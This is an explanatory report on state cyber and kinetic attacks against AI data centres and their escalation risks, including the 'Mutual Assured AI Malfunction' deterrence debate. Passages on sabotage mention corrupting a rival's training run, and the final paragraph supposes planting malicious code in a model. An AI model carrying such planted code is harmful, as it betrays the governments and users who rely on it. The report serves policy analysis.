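# Cyberattacks between nations over AI infrastructure and the risk of escalation

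## What is at stake and what counts as escalation

AI infrastructure consists of the data centres, chips, chip plants, power supplies, cooling systems and cables that companies need to train and run AI models. Private companies own most of it, but governments have come to see it as a source of national power, which makes it a possible target. A rival state can launch a cyber operation, breaking into computer systems to spy, prepare for a later attack, disrupt or destroy. It can also launch a kinetic attack, which uses physical force such as a missile, drone or bomb.

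The fear is that a cyber operation could lead to a physical attack. During a political crisis, one state might hack the data centres on which its rival's AI depends. The rival might retaliate, perhaps with military force, and a dispute that neither government meant to fight over could become a war. The most dangerous setting would be a crisis over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims and where many of the world's advanced chips are made.

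### From the chip plant to the data centre

The chain starts in chip plants that make accelerators, the specialised processors that do AI's arithmetic. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Accelerators need very fast memory alongside them. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects a shortage of that memory to last until at least the end of 2027.

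Builders stack the accelerators in racks. A current Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs, stands a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from the research group Epoch AI. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so operators run liquid through metal plates on the chips. The liquid passes its heat to water, and chillers or cooling towers outside the building release the heat into the air. Electricity comes from the public grid, on-site gas turbines or both, with diesel generators as backup. Cables carry data in and out.

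An attacker can disrupt a country's AI capacity without reaching its chips. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes that capacity as the joint product of chips, electricity, water, data and skilled staff, so it still stalls if a country has plenty of chips but runs short of power or water. A rival could attack any of these inputs with drones or by hacking. The paper's model is a causal diagram without numbers, so it can identify possible points of attack but cannot rank them.

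The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, owned by Amazon and used by the AI company Anthropic. In November 2026 its computing equipment could draw about 1,037 megawatts, while the whole city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. Epoch bases its estimates on satellite pictures, permits and company statements, and about four in five should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so New Carlisle's lead over the second-largest site, at 946 megawatts, may not be real. The growth trend is clearer, with the record for a single site doubling about every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page.

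Such a site costs tens of billions of dollars. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimated a typical price of $44 billion for each gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Epoch AI also estimates the yearly cost of a typical one-gigawatt site at about $8.5 billion, with the purchase price spread over the life of the equipment. At that rate, a day of complete standstill wastes a little over $20 million. That loss would hurt a company but would be a weak reason for war. Lasting damage would be a stronger one, and several features of these sites make it possible.

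Nobody can move a gigawatt data centre, and hiding one is nearly impossible because the chillers have to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph them. Even without secret intelligence, Epoch learns of sites from public sources such as company announcements and news reports, and it sometimes estimates a site's power from the cooling equipment in satellite images.

Rebuilding is slow too. Sites in Epoch AI's 2025 database took between one and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt, with some of that time still projected. Even if the chips survived an attack, a repair could be held up by supporting equipment, such as the transformers that step down the voltage of the site's incoming power. Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* cites a 2025 survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that found an average wait of 128 weeks for a large power transformer in the United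 States. The same article quotes Patrick Tarver, a broker who denies that there is a shortage. He has an interest in saying so because he sells transformers, but even he offers delivery within 12 to 14 months of approving the drawings. For gas turbines, the newsletter *The IEA Weighs in* gives a lead time of five years. These equipment waits are for new orders, and an owner would wait less if it had spare parts or if a government moved it to the front of the queue.

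In September 2026, 86 of these sites held an estimated 44% of global AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (Brookings, 2026) distinguishes them from the telephone and data networks that intelligence services have long targeted, because so much value is concentrated in one facility that losing it could quickly become a strategic disadvantage.

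But no single strike would shut down American AI. New Carlisle has only about 7% of the power capacity of the 96 sites in Epoch AI's database, and the database is far from complete. Outsiders also often cannot tell who is using the chips inside a building, so an attacker who wants to stop one company's training run may hit something else.

The harm an attack does beyond its immediate target could also matter a good deal. Data centres serve many customers, and Vogt and Kollars (2026), writing for the Modern War Institute, point out that an attack on one harms every organisation that relies on it, as banks and payment platforms found when Iranian drones struck Amazon's sites in the Gulf in March 2026. Governments use the term critical infrastructure for systems whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as power, water, ports, hospitals and telecommunications. Britain announced in 2024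 that it would add data centres to its list, and European Union law sets security duties for their operators, as Jabbour notes in *When data centres become targets* (2026). By using the label, a government signals to rivals that it would take an attack seriously, without saying how it would respond.

### Four reasons to break in

States break into each other's computers for four broad purposes. Espionage means copying information while leaving the system running. Pre-positioning means gaining hidden access in peacetime to disrupt the system later. Disruption means stopping a system for a while. In December 2015, for example, hackers cut the power to some 230,000 customers in Ukraine. Destruction means breaking equipment, and the malicious program Stuxnet did this in Iran's nuclear programme before Stuxnet was discovered in 2010.

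An AI data centre could be a target for espionage, pre-positioning, disruption or destruction. A spy would want the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because someone who copies them could run the model elsewhere. An intruder might pre-position by leaving a hidden account on the system that controls the cooling pumps, and could later use it to shut the site down for an afternoon or try to wreck some of its hardware.

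A security team that finds an intruder in its network may not be able to tell whether it has caught a spy or a saboteur. The intruder has probably stolen an employee's login, moved from one machine to the next, mapped the system and left a way to get back in. Spies and saboteurs both do this because they need the same access and the same map. They differ in the last step, which may come months later or never, and which the intruder has not yet taken when the team finds them.

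The location of an intrusion gives some clue to its purpose. The controls of a cooling plant contain little worth stealing, so an intruder there looks more like a saboteur than a spy. But armed forces prepare for wars they do not expect to fight, and the government behind the intrusion may not have decided whether it will ever use the access, so there may be no settled purpose for the victim to discover.

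Governments generally tolerate espionage, since they all practise it, so a victim that mistakes sabotage for spying may tolerate that too and lose the site at the worst moment of a crisis. If it instead mistakes spying for sabotage, it may retaliate against something it would normally have let pass, and the other side will see the retaliation as the first attack. Spying and sabotage are harder to tell apart at AI data centres than at most targets, because the secrets worth stealing and the machinery worth breaking are on the same premises.

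### What counts as escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan and colleagues, 2008), a RAND Corporation study with advice for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. Whether an act crosses a threshold therefore depends largely on how each side sees it, and two governments may see it differently. In 1995, during NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serbs, planners chose cruise missiles for one target because the missiles suited the job. Serb leaders concluded that NATO had stepped up the fight because it had not used that weapon before in the war.

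Sometimes a government does not know its own threshold for escalation. Morgan and colleagues give the example of an attack on American satellites. After decades of study, analysts could not say with confidence how the United States would respond, and its leaders might not know until it happened. Morgan and colleagues also worried that satellites were tempting targets, because American forces relied on them heavily and had few ways to protect them. Much of this applies to AI data centres. A rival may find them threatening, their owners cannot easily defend them, and hardly any government has had to decide what response the loss of one would justify.

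Escalation can come about in three ways, and *Dangerous Thresholds* has historical examples of each:

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | A government crosses a threshold knowingly, to gain an advantage or send a signal | Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War to strangle the British economy |
| Inadvertent | A government acts on purpose but does not expect the other side to see the act as escalatory | United Nations forces advanced into North Korea in 1950, and China entered the war |
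| Accidental | Something happens that no leader intended | German bombers hit London by mistake in August 1940, and Britain bombed Berlin the next night |

The same three kinds of escalation are easy to imagine in a cyber conflict. A government might black out a rival's data centre as a warning. Its spies might steal model weights, and the victim might mistake the theft for the start of a sabotage campaign. Or code its hackers wrote to stop one company's pumps might spread to a hospital.

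Each type needs a different remedy. Threats can deter a deliberate attacker, but not someone who doesn't realise they are crossing a line and needs to be told where it is. Preventing accidents requires tighter control over one's own people. These remedies can also conflict. A government that spells out which intrusions it would treat as an attack reduces the risk of misunderstanding, but also tells a determined rival how far it can safely go.

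An inadvertent step by one government can lead another to go to war deliberately. In the Korean case, China's leaders made a deliberate decision to send in their army. Washington had considered that possibility and misjudged it as unlikely enough to dismiss. The Center for a New American Security (2024) says misunderstanding rarely leads to war, finding few conflicts in history that broke out without the approval of political leaders, but a count of unauthorised wars leaves out cases like Korea.

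Strategists also distinguish increases in intensity from increases in scope. Vertical escalation makes the fighting more intense, as when the United States sent B-52 bombers against Hanoi in 1972. Horizontal escalation widens it, as when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel during the Gulf War of 1991. A move from hacking to bombing can count as both. It is vertical because it brings in a more violent weapon, and the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies would also class it as horizontal because it moves the conflict into a new domain.

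The risk of war depends less on what a move is called than on whether leaders hesitate to make it. Strategists use the term "firebreak" for a threshold that decision-makers are reluctant to cross. If there is a strong firebreak between hacking and bombing, two states could damage each other's computers for a long time without firing a shot. It would be hardest to maintain when the victim cannot retaliate in kind, meaning with the same type of attack, such as hitting a data centre after losing one. The two leading AI powers do not have matching targets. In Epoch AI's comparison, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site. A government that suffers a large loss and has few comparable targets to hit must either accept the loss or retaliate with a different kind of weapon.

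### The question and the evidence

No publicly known hacking between states has led to war, even when the hackers turned off part of a country's electricity. Attacks on AI infrastructure might be different if leaders believed that AI would decide the balance of power and that the damage would take years to repair. But they might equally turn out like most earlier hacks, which victims absorbed, investigated and answered with sanctions or hacks of their own.

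The evidence comes from theories of how governments weigh retaliation, engineering studies of what an attack would break, forensic work on who carried out past attacks, and case histories and datasets of cyber conflict. It also includes the 2026 strikes on data centres, intrusions that governments and companies have found in their own networks, wargames, opinion surveys, and the laws and agreements that states have accepted. These sources may disagree because the historical record contains only the attacks that governments were willing to make, probably the ones they judged safe, while wargame players can try dangerous attacks without facing the consequences.

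## Theories of why cyberattacks do or do not escalate

Political scientists have no example of a war that began with a cyberattack, so they reason from how the tools work and how governments behave under pressure. *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation* (Healey and Singh, 2025) divides the field into "worriers" and "doubters". The two camps mostly agree that states have hacked each other more and more aggressively, and that this has not yet led to conventional war. They disagree about whether this pattern would hold in a serious crisis between great powers.

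### The case for danger

Those who worry about escalation start from the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (Buchanan, 2017) applies this idea to hacking. Two governments that mean each other no harm but do not trust each other will often find it prudent to break into each other's systems, because looking inside a rival's networks is a good way to learn what attacks the rival is preparing. If the rival finds the intruder, it may mistake this defensive spying for preparation for an attack.

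Buchanan and Cunningham's *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) explains that a serious cyberattack needs months or years of groundwork inside the victim's own network. Stuxnet, for example, was tailored so closely to Iran's centrifuges that it would have been useless against North Korea's. A government that wants the option of a wartime cyberattack therefore has to break in during peacetime. Missiles create less of this need because a government can build and test them at home.

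A state caught hacking another cannot easily reassure the victim. Admitting to other intrusions would help the victim remove them, and a promise that the hackers are only spying means little because they could later use the same access for sabotage. There is some evidence that the hackers behind Ukraine's 2015 blackout began as spies.

In the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, scholars at China's Academy of Military Science wrote that an operator could turn cyber reconnaissance into an attack by pressing a key. Yet they thought such reconnaissance was unlikely to set off a crisis or a war. Buchanan and Cunningham suspect that the scholars overlooked the risk of escalation, but concede that they may have considered it and judged it manageable.

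Buchanan and Cunningham describe four ways that discovering a network intrusion during a crisis could push leaders towards fighting. Leaders may fear that their forces will become less effective, and so prefer to act now. They may take the intrusion as proof of hostile plans they already suspected because of the crisis. Surprise can turn to anger, which makes people more willing to take risks, or to fear, which makes them more cautious. The technicians who know that such intrusions are routine may also be absent when alarmed generals and ministers decide what to do.

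A misreading would be most dangerous if it involved nuclear weapons. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, wrote about entanglement, strategists' term for the sharing of command systems between nuclear and conventional forces. These systems include the satellites and communication links that leaders use to detect attacks and give orders. An enemy that attacks such a system to win a conventional battle may appear to be preparing a nuclear strike. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, added that hacking could create the same false impression if the victim mistook spying for an attack, if malicious code aimed at a conventional network spread to a nuclear one, or if the victim blamed its opponent for somebody else's intrusion.

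A government only has to believe that an attack is under way for this to happen. Skilled hackers can hide, so a government that fears them may suspect an attack when an ageing component fails. Acton also noted that American policy explicitly kept open the option of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command systems. But he limited his argument to nuclear forces and their command systems, and judged other cyber risks less serious. His argument would apply to a commercial data centre only if armed forces ran work there that they thought they needed in order to fight.

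Hackers can also lose their secret access when the victim updates its software. General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, said in 2019 that American cyber capabilities rarely last six months. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) quotes him as evidence for restraint, but a government that expects war could instead use its access before losing it. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) compares this with Japan's position in December 1941, when it had secret torpedoes that worked in shallow harbours and an enemy that might soon find a counter to them.

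Leaders who fear losing the chance to act first have less time to decide. Tracing an intruder, working out what the code does and cleaning the network are all slow, and Acton warns that in a crisis leaders may have to respond before the investigators finish. In February 1998, American officials preparing to bomb Iraq found hackers in military networks and assumed that Baghdad was responsible, but the hackers were three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor.

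### The case for restraint

Borghard and Lonergan argue that hacking between states has not escalated largely because of the limits of the tools. One limit is that it is hard to retaliate on time. The same bomb can destroy a hangar or a factory, but hackers often have to tailor their code to the target, and the most important targets tend to run customised systems with no internet connection. Gathering the intelligence for an operation may take 100 times the resources of the operation itself. A government that wants to retaliate next week may only have access to targets that don't matter much.

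AI may shorten this work. Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, expect AI to expose more weaknesses and improve the tools for attacking them. Healey and Singh point out that defenders can also use AI to find and fix weaknesses, and they doubt that anyone can confidently say which effect will be larger.

Even a government with good access may be unable to do much harm. Most cyberattacks affect data, and victims can often restore it from backups. Borghard and Lonergan use Hurricane Sandy as a worst case. The storm cut off power to more than 8.5 million people in the United States in 2012, some of them for weeks or months. The outages led to about 50 deaths, which they consider few compared with the toll of even a limited military operation. This comparison somewhat understates the risk of escalation, because people would be angrier about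 50 deaths if a foreign government had caused them, and more likely to want revenge.

Borghard and Lonergan also expect governments to hesitate before using the access they have. An attack is likely to expose that access and so end a source of intelligence that may have taken years to build, a problem they call "use it and lose it". The attacker can also deny involvement, and tempers have time to cool while the victim works out who was responsible.

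Both camps agree that access to an adversary's networks can be lost and that attribution is slow, but they draw opposite conclusions because they imagine leaders in different situations. A leader who expects years of peace will keep the access and go on spying, while one who expects war within days has little reason to hold off using it. Slow attribution gives a patient government time to think, but a frightened one may guess who attacked it. Borghard and Lonergan accept part of this argument, conceding that the incentive to strike early may exist when the stakes are high.

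They make another concession that matters for AI infrastructure. The greatest danger, in their view, is a high-stakes dispute in which one side wants to escalate but cannot do it by hacking, and so might turn to physical force. They expect this to be rare, but it means the weakness of cyber tools, which usually favours restraint, could occasionally push a government towards bombing.

Countries may also show restraint because people feel less need to retaliate for hacking than for physical attacks. In a survey, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were much more reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack with the same effects. They concluded that a firebreak separates hacking from physical force. If leaders share this reluctance, a country might not respond with bombs when hackers knock out a power plant,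 even if it would have done so after a missile strike on the plant.

Nobody has fully explained the result. According to *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later study of public support for retaliation, people react to cyber and conventional terrorism in psychologically similar ways, so it isn't clear why they want different responses from their government. Without an explanation, it is hard to know whether the reluctance would persist after a much larger attack. Healey and Jervis also find the survey worrying because an enemy may decide it can get away with a surprise cyberattack if Americans will not take one too seriously.

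Leaders can also use hacking as a substitute for bombing. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off air strikes that might have killed about 150 people, but let a cyber operation against Iranian computer systems go ahead. Iran did not respond with violence. Wargames and survey experiments described in The Monkey Cage (2018) also suggested that cyber operations may moderate a crisis. But this only works if both sides want to avoid a fight. Trump correctly expected Iran to tolerate the hack, but a president could not expect that of a government already set on war.

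Some theorists hope that constant hacking can bring stability. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argue that rivals learn each other's limits by repeatedly testing them. Their argument supports the American strategy of persistent engagement, under which Cyber Command operates continually against foreign hackers. Healey and Snyder looked for this stability after eight years and saw no obvious fall in hostile activity. They doubt that the rivals can learn common rules, because each regards its own hacking as acceptable and the other's as a violation.

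### How a crisis could reverse the effect

Healey and Jervis think that the worriers and the doubters are describing different conditions. In calm times, hacking relieves pressure because leaders can respond to a provocation without killing anyone. In an acute crisis, the same tools add to the pressure. Their theory of "situational cyber stability" has four mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Conditions | What happens |
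|---|---|---|
| Pressure release | Relative peace, or both sides strongly want to limit the conflict | Leaders hack instead of using force |
| Spark | Hacking between rivals grows more aggressive | A cyberattack causes a crisis |
| Pull out the big guns | Crises over other issues become frequent | Leaders try riskier cyberattacks, and victims tolerate less |
| Escalation inversion | A crisis is acute and war seems likely | Each side is tempted to hack first, which can bring on the war |

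The escalation inversion depends on leaders believing that a surprise attack would benefit them, whether or not it would. The historian Lawrence Freedman doubts it would. Hackers cannot occupy territory, so the victim would start restoring its systems and might respond with conventional force. This is a good reason not to launch such an attack, but a leader who believes it would help could still start a war.

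Years of harmless exchanges may also lead officials to believe that hacking is safe, and so to use it carelessly in a crisis, when it no longer is. Healey and Snyder suspect that cyber conflict has seemed stable because the great powers have gone unusually long without a war. They compare hacking with colonial competition before 1914, which many observers have described as a safety valve, though it eventually failed to prevent war. If they are right, the past three decades offer little guidance about a confrontation over Taiwan.

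The theory is hard to test, however, because it fits a long record without escalation but would also fit a war. Its predictions differ from the doubters' mainly in a severe crisis between major powers, and Buchanan and Cunningham noted in 2020 that the United States and China had not had a military crisis since they developed offensive cyber forces. Healey and Jervis rely partly on comparisons with Pearl Harbor and the mobilisation timetables of 1914. A speaker in Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026) calls such analogies "kind of irresponsible" because they can draw attention to worst cases or unlikely events.

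### An invented crisis over Taiwan

Suppose China's coast guard announces that it will inspect every ship bound for Taiwan. This is a quarantine, in which a state uses its coast guard or navy to control traffic to and from a territory without declaring a blockade. The United States prepares to send a supply convoy, and nobody has fired a shot yet.

Both governments now search their networks more carefully. American defenders find Chinese hackers in the software that tracks containers at several Pacific ports, through which the army plans to ship equipment. Buchanan and Cunningham's reasoning suggests that officials would think it prudent to assume the hackers were preparing to delay an American deployment. Borghard and Lonergan's argument suggests that the discovery is closer to good news, because the defenders can fix the vulnerability and China loses an option.

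The chain of events could stop here, with a clean-up and a private warning. But Chinese commanders would see their access to American networks shrinking just as war began to look more likely. Healey and Jervis would expect them to feel more tempted to use the access they had left.

On the fifth day, the software fails at three ports. The cranes still work, but nobody knows which container is where. In 1998, the American general John Campbell similarly worried that an intrusion into military logistics could cause real problems for a deployment by disabling just one part of the system.

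Those who doubt that cyberattacks escalate would expect engineers to restore the software and Washington to treat the loss as serious but tolerable. With nobody dead, Kreps and Schneider's firebreak should also hold, and the public would be slow to demand missile strikes. Beijing may have chosen the hack as a substitute for firing on the convoy. If Washington understood that, the two sides might settle into trading hacks. But an invader would also want to delay the convoy, so Washington could conclude that an invasion was about to begin. Escalation is most likely to stop here if the ports recover before the convoy has to sail.

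Two nights later, a large data centre in the Midwest shuts down because its cooling has failed. The operator does not yet know why it failed or how long repairs will take. After the attack on the ports, almost everyone in Washington blames China. They could be making any of the mistakes that Acton describes in nuclear systems. Another state may have taken advantage of the crisis, the code from the ports may have spread through a shared supplier, or a pump may have broken. Evidence for any of these explanations could halt the escalation if it arrived in time.

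Those who doubt that cyberattacks escalate think an outage with no deaths and no clear culprit gives a government reason to wait. Entanglement theory implies that the response would depend heavily on who had been using the chips. If a company was training a model there, the loss is mainly commercial. If intelligence analysts were using the site to track Chinese ships, Washington has lost some of its information about the crisis and may fear that an attack will follow.

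The president now has to choose a response but may be unable to retaliate in kind, because China has few comparable sites and Cyber Command may not have access to any of them. This is close to the situation that Borghard and Lonergan consider most dangerous. The firebreak would still discourage a missile strike, but Healey and Jervis would expect it to weaken once officials thought war was coming anyway.

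Buchanan and Cunningham add that a government is more likely to escalate deliberately if it is militarily stronger than its rival, has a lot at stake, or does not face several hostile states in cyberspace. The United States faces several, which favours caution, but it might also have a lot at stake in Taiwan. The president could still stop the escalation by imposing sanctions, approving a limited hack or deciding not to go to war over a data centre.

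Beijing would face the same uncertainty after a limited hack. If Cyber Command disrupted the network that coordinates the coast guard ships, and China's missile forces depended on part of it, Chinese leaders would have to decide whether the Americans wanted to break the quarantine or to blind them before an attack. Entanglement is most dangerous in this case because the confusion involves the command of nuclear weapons. Buchanan and Cunningham also point out that China's military inferiority used to give it a strong reason to hold back, which may weaken in future.

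This crisis would end in war only if leaders missed every one of these chances to de-escalate, so a single hack is unlikely to lead to war. But de-escalating becomes harder as the crisis goes on, because officials who are already angry about the ports will be less patient about the data centre.

### Where AI data centres strain the theories

The case for restraint depends on the damage from a cyberattack usually being temporary. That would hold if hackers could only shut a site down for a few days. But if they could use its cooling or power controls to ruin its chips or transformers, the owner could not restore them from a backup and would face long waits for new equipment. The prospect of lasting damage could also make attackers more careful, since hacking is tempting partly because they think the victim can easily recover.

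The firebreak argument is stronger when both sides can tell civilian targets from military ones. This is difficult in data centres with many customers, where an attacker aiming at a company's training run might disable a military system by mistake. Acton suggests that states could agree not to hack each other's nuclear command systems, but expects them to struggle to define those systems because some also serve conventional forces. Commercial data centres would be even harder to define, since an operator can move a customer's work to another building without outsiders noticing.

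Those who doubt that cyberattacks escalate also assume the stakes are modest. Russian hackers launched the NotPetya attack in 2017, which cost about $10 billion, and no government treated it as an act of war. By that measure, even a long outage at a large data centre would be tolerable. But leaders who expect AI to decide the balance of power may see a delay of a few months as a strategic defeat, and a rival who shared that belief would have a reason to cause the delay.

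## Would states sabotage a rival's AI project?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, argues that the motive to sabotage a rival's AI project could help keep the peace. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They predicted that no great power would let a rival win a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. They reasoned that a government would hesitate to bid for dominance if it knew this would provoke sabotage. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

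Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the paper contains both a forecast and a recommendation. The forecast is that states will threaten each other's AI projects and that these threats will slow the projects down. The recommendation is that governments should strengthen this arrangement because the alternatives are worse. The forecast could be only half right, if states sabotage each other's data centres but none of them slows down.

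### How MAIM would work

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that governments could not rely on a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully. A rival that kept control of the AI could develop new weapons faster than anyone else, and might even find a way to defeat nuclear deterrence. If the rival lost control, the AI itself would endanger everyone.

The biggest worry is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. The United States and China may be only months apart in AI, but a country that started a recursion first might turn those months into an overwhelming lead.

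The proposed responses form an escalation ladder. The first step is espionage to find out what the rival is doing. The second is covert sabotage like Stuxnet, perhaps by corrupting a training run so that the finished model works badly. The next steps are open cyberattacks, kinetic attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that escalating gradually gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a mild method is enough before trying a harsher one.

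Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought governments would have to act to keep the threats stable. They wanted governments to declare their escalation ladders in advance, so that a rival would recognise a small act of sabotage as a warning, and companies to build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. They also proposed inspections and other transparency measures, so that nobody would attack data centres that only ran chatbots.

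Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is only loosely comparable to nuclear mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAD, a country may own any number of warheads and its rival retaliates only after an attack, whereas under MAIM the rival acts before the AI project is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They conclude that MAIM does not share some of MAD's requirements, such as weapons that survive a first strike or proof of who attacked. A company whose training runs keep failing has a reason to slow down even if it never learns who is responsible.

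But this difference also makes MAIM harder to sustain. Under nuclear deterrence, leaders don't have to act unless they are attacked, while under MAIM they must watch a rival's research in peacetime and decide when it has become dangerous enough to attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Mazarr thinks this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first.

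### What a government would have to believe

A simple inequality shows when sabotage would look worthwhile:

q · s · L > e · W

On the left, q is the perceived chance that the rival will gain a decisive advantage if nobody interferes, s is the share of that risk that sabotage would remove, and L is the loss if the rival succeeds. On the right, e is the chance that the sabotage causes a war, and W is the loss from that war.

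Suppose s is 0.3, L is 100, e is 0.1 and W is 80. If leaders put q at 0.2, the left side is 6 and the right side is 8, so they hold back. If they put q at 0.3, the left side rises to 9 and they attack. The threshold is about 0.27. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. But they show how two governments with the same spies and weapons could make opposite decisions because their estimates of the rival's chance of success differ slightly, whatever the true chance is.

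There is a little evidence that such beliefs matter. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government after the arrival of human-level AI. Those who thought the first country to get it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

The inequality also helps to explain the ladder, because harsher attacks should remove more of the risk but are more likely to start a war. Keeping L at 100 and W at 80, some invented values for three steps give these tipping points:

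| Action | Share of risk removed (s) | Chance of war (e) | Pays if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert hack | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Open cyberattack | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.27 |
| Missile strike | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

With these values, a missile strike is never the best choice when an open cyberattack is available, even for a government certain that its rival will win. But if hacking has failed or is impossible, a strike becomes better than doing nothing once q passes 0.67, which is the shift from hacking to force that Borghard and Lonergan feared.

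This assumes that leaders fear domination more than war. If they thought a nuclear war would be three times as bad as domination, W would be 300, and an open cyberattack would break even only if they were certain the rival would otherwise win.

### Whether a government could see the danger coming

A state can stop a dangerous project only if it notices it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states would. Spies can count chips and photograph buildings, but satellite images don't reveal better algorithms. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised by how much it had achieved with limited resources. Advanced AI work is also spread across a dozen or more American laboratories, and a breakthrough at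 any of them might come too fast for a foreign intelligence service to follow.

Mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one could do just as much damage. In Arnold's example, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service, but Washington concludes that it is racing for superintelligence and sabotages the project. Fear of such misjudgments could then lead each side to expect an attack as soon as it looks close to success, giving both a reason to attack first.

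Even a country with good intelligence on a rival's AI project would have to decide what to look for. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps. A country could approach superintelligence without taking any single step that seemed worth a war, a tactic known as salami slicing. MIRI thinks that a red line at fully automated research would leave almost no time to react. An earlier line is difficult to draw because a model that is better at programming is usually also better at AI research, and even its developers cannot reliably predict what it will be able to do.

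Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to disrupt it. They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Governments could clarify their limits in talks, and if the talks failed, a small act of sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far.

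The power grid is a weak comparison, though. Everyone would notice a national blackout, so the only uncertainty is how the United States would respond. With automated research, a rival may not know whether the development it fears has happened. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably already visible in the work AI coding agents do for AI developers. No publicly known campaign of sabotage has followed. Governments may have a different threshold for sabotage, or may not yet have considered what it should be.

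Inspections would help with all of this, but it is hard to see how to get them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a government cannot convincingly threaten to sabotage activity it cannot observe. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with ordinary espionage and let formal verification develop later. That is plausible, but in the meantime each side would be breaking into the other's data centres to monitor them, and might mistake the other's spies for saboteurs.

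Hendrycks and Khoja answer more generally that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts their proposals. This is a fair defence of the recommendation, but it doesn't make the forecast less alarming, because they concede that frightened governments with bad information might attack too early.

### Whether sabotage would do more than delay

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation that would outweigh the gains even if the action succeeds. Sabotaging an AI project is a form of denial, and MIRI doubts that it would be very effective. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice if someone were corrupting it, and they could go back to an earlier saved version. An attack on the hardware would have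 to reach many machines of different designs, run by different companies, before anyone switched off the power. In two tabletop exercises about advanced AI, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects covertly. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's analysis, had yet to see this stop AI development, though he accepts that the sample is small.

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, made a similar objection in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country could spread its training over many sites or move it underground.

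The RAND researchers also questioned whether the threat would deter anyone. A government that gives in is certain to lose its AI programme, whereas one that ignores the threat loses it only if the sabotage works. If it risks losing nothing else, it may as well carry on.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. States could reserve sabotage for the most dangerous methods, such as recursion, which would give a rival a reason to choose safer ones. A rival that went ahead anyway would have to spend money and time on protection, which would slow its research. Large data centres are also hard to put underground because they give off so much heat. If a rival did harden its sites and refuse to negotiate, its intentions would at least be clear.

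Delaney suggests another way sabotage could do lasting harm, without destroying any chips. China might plant malicious code in an American model, or just claim to have done so, and the United States might then be afraid to use the model for military work.

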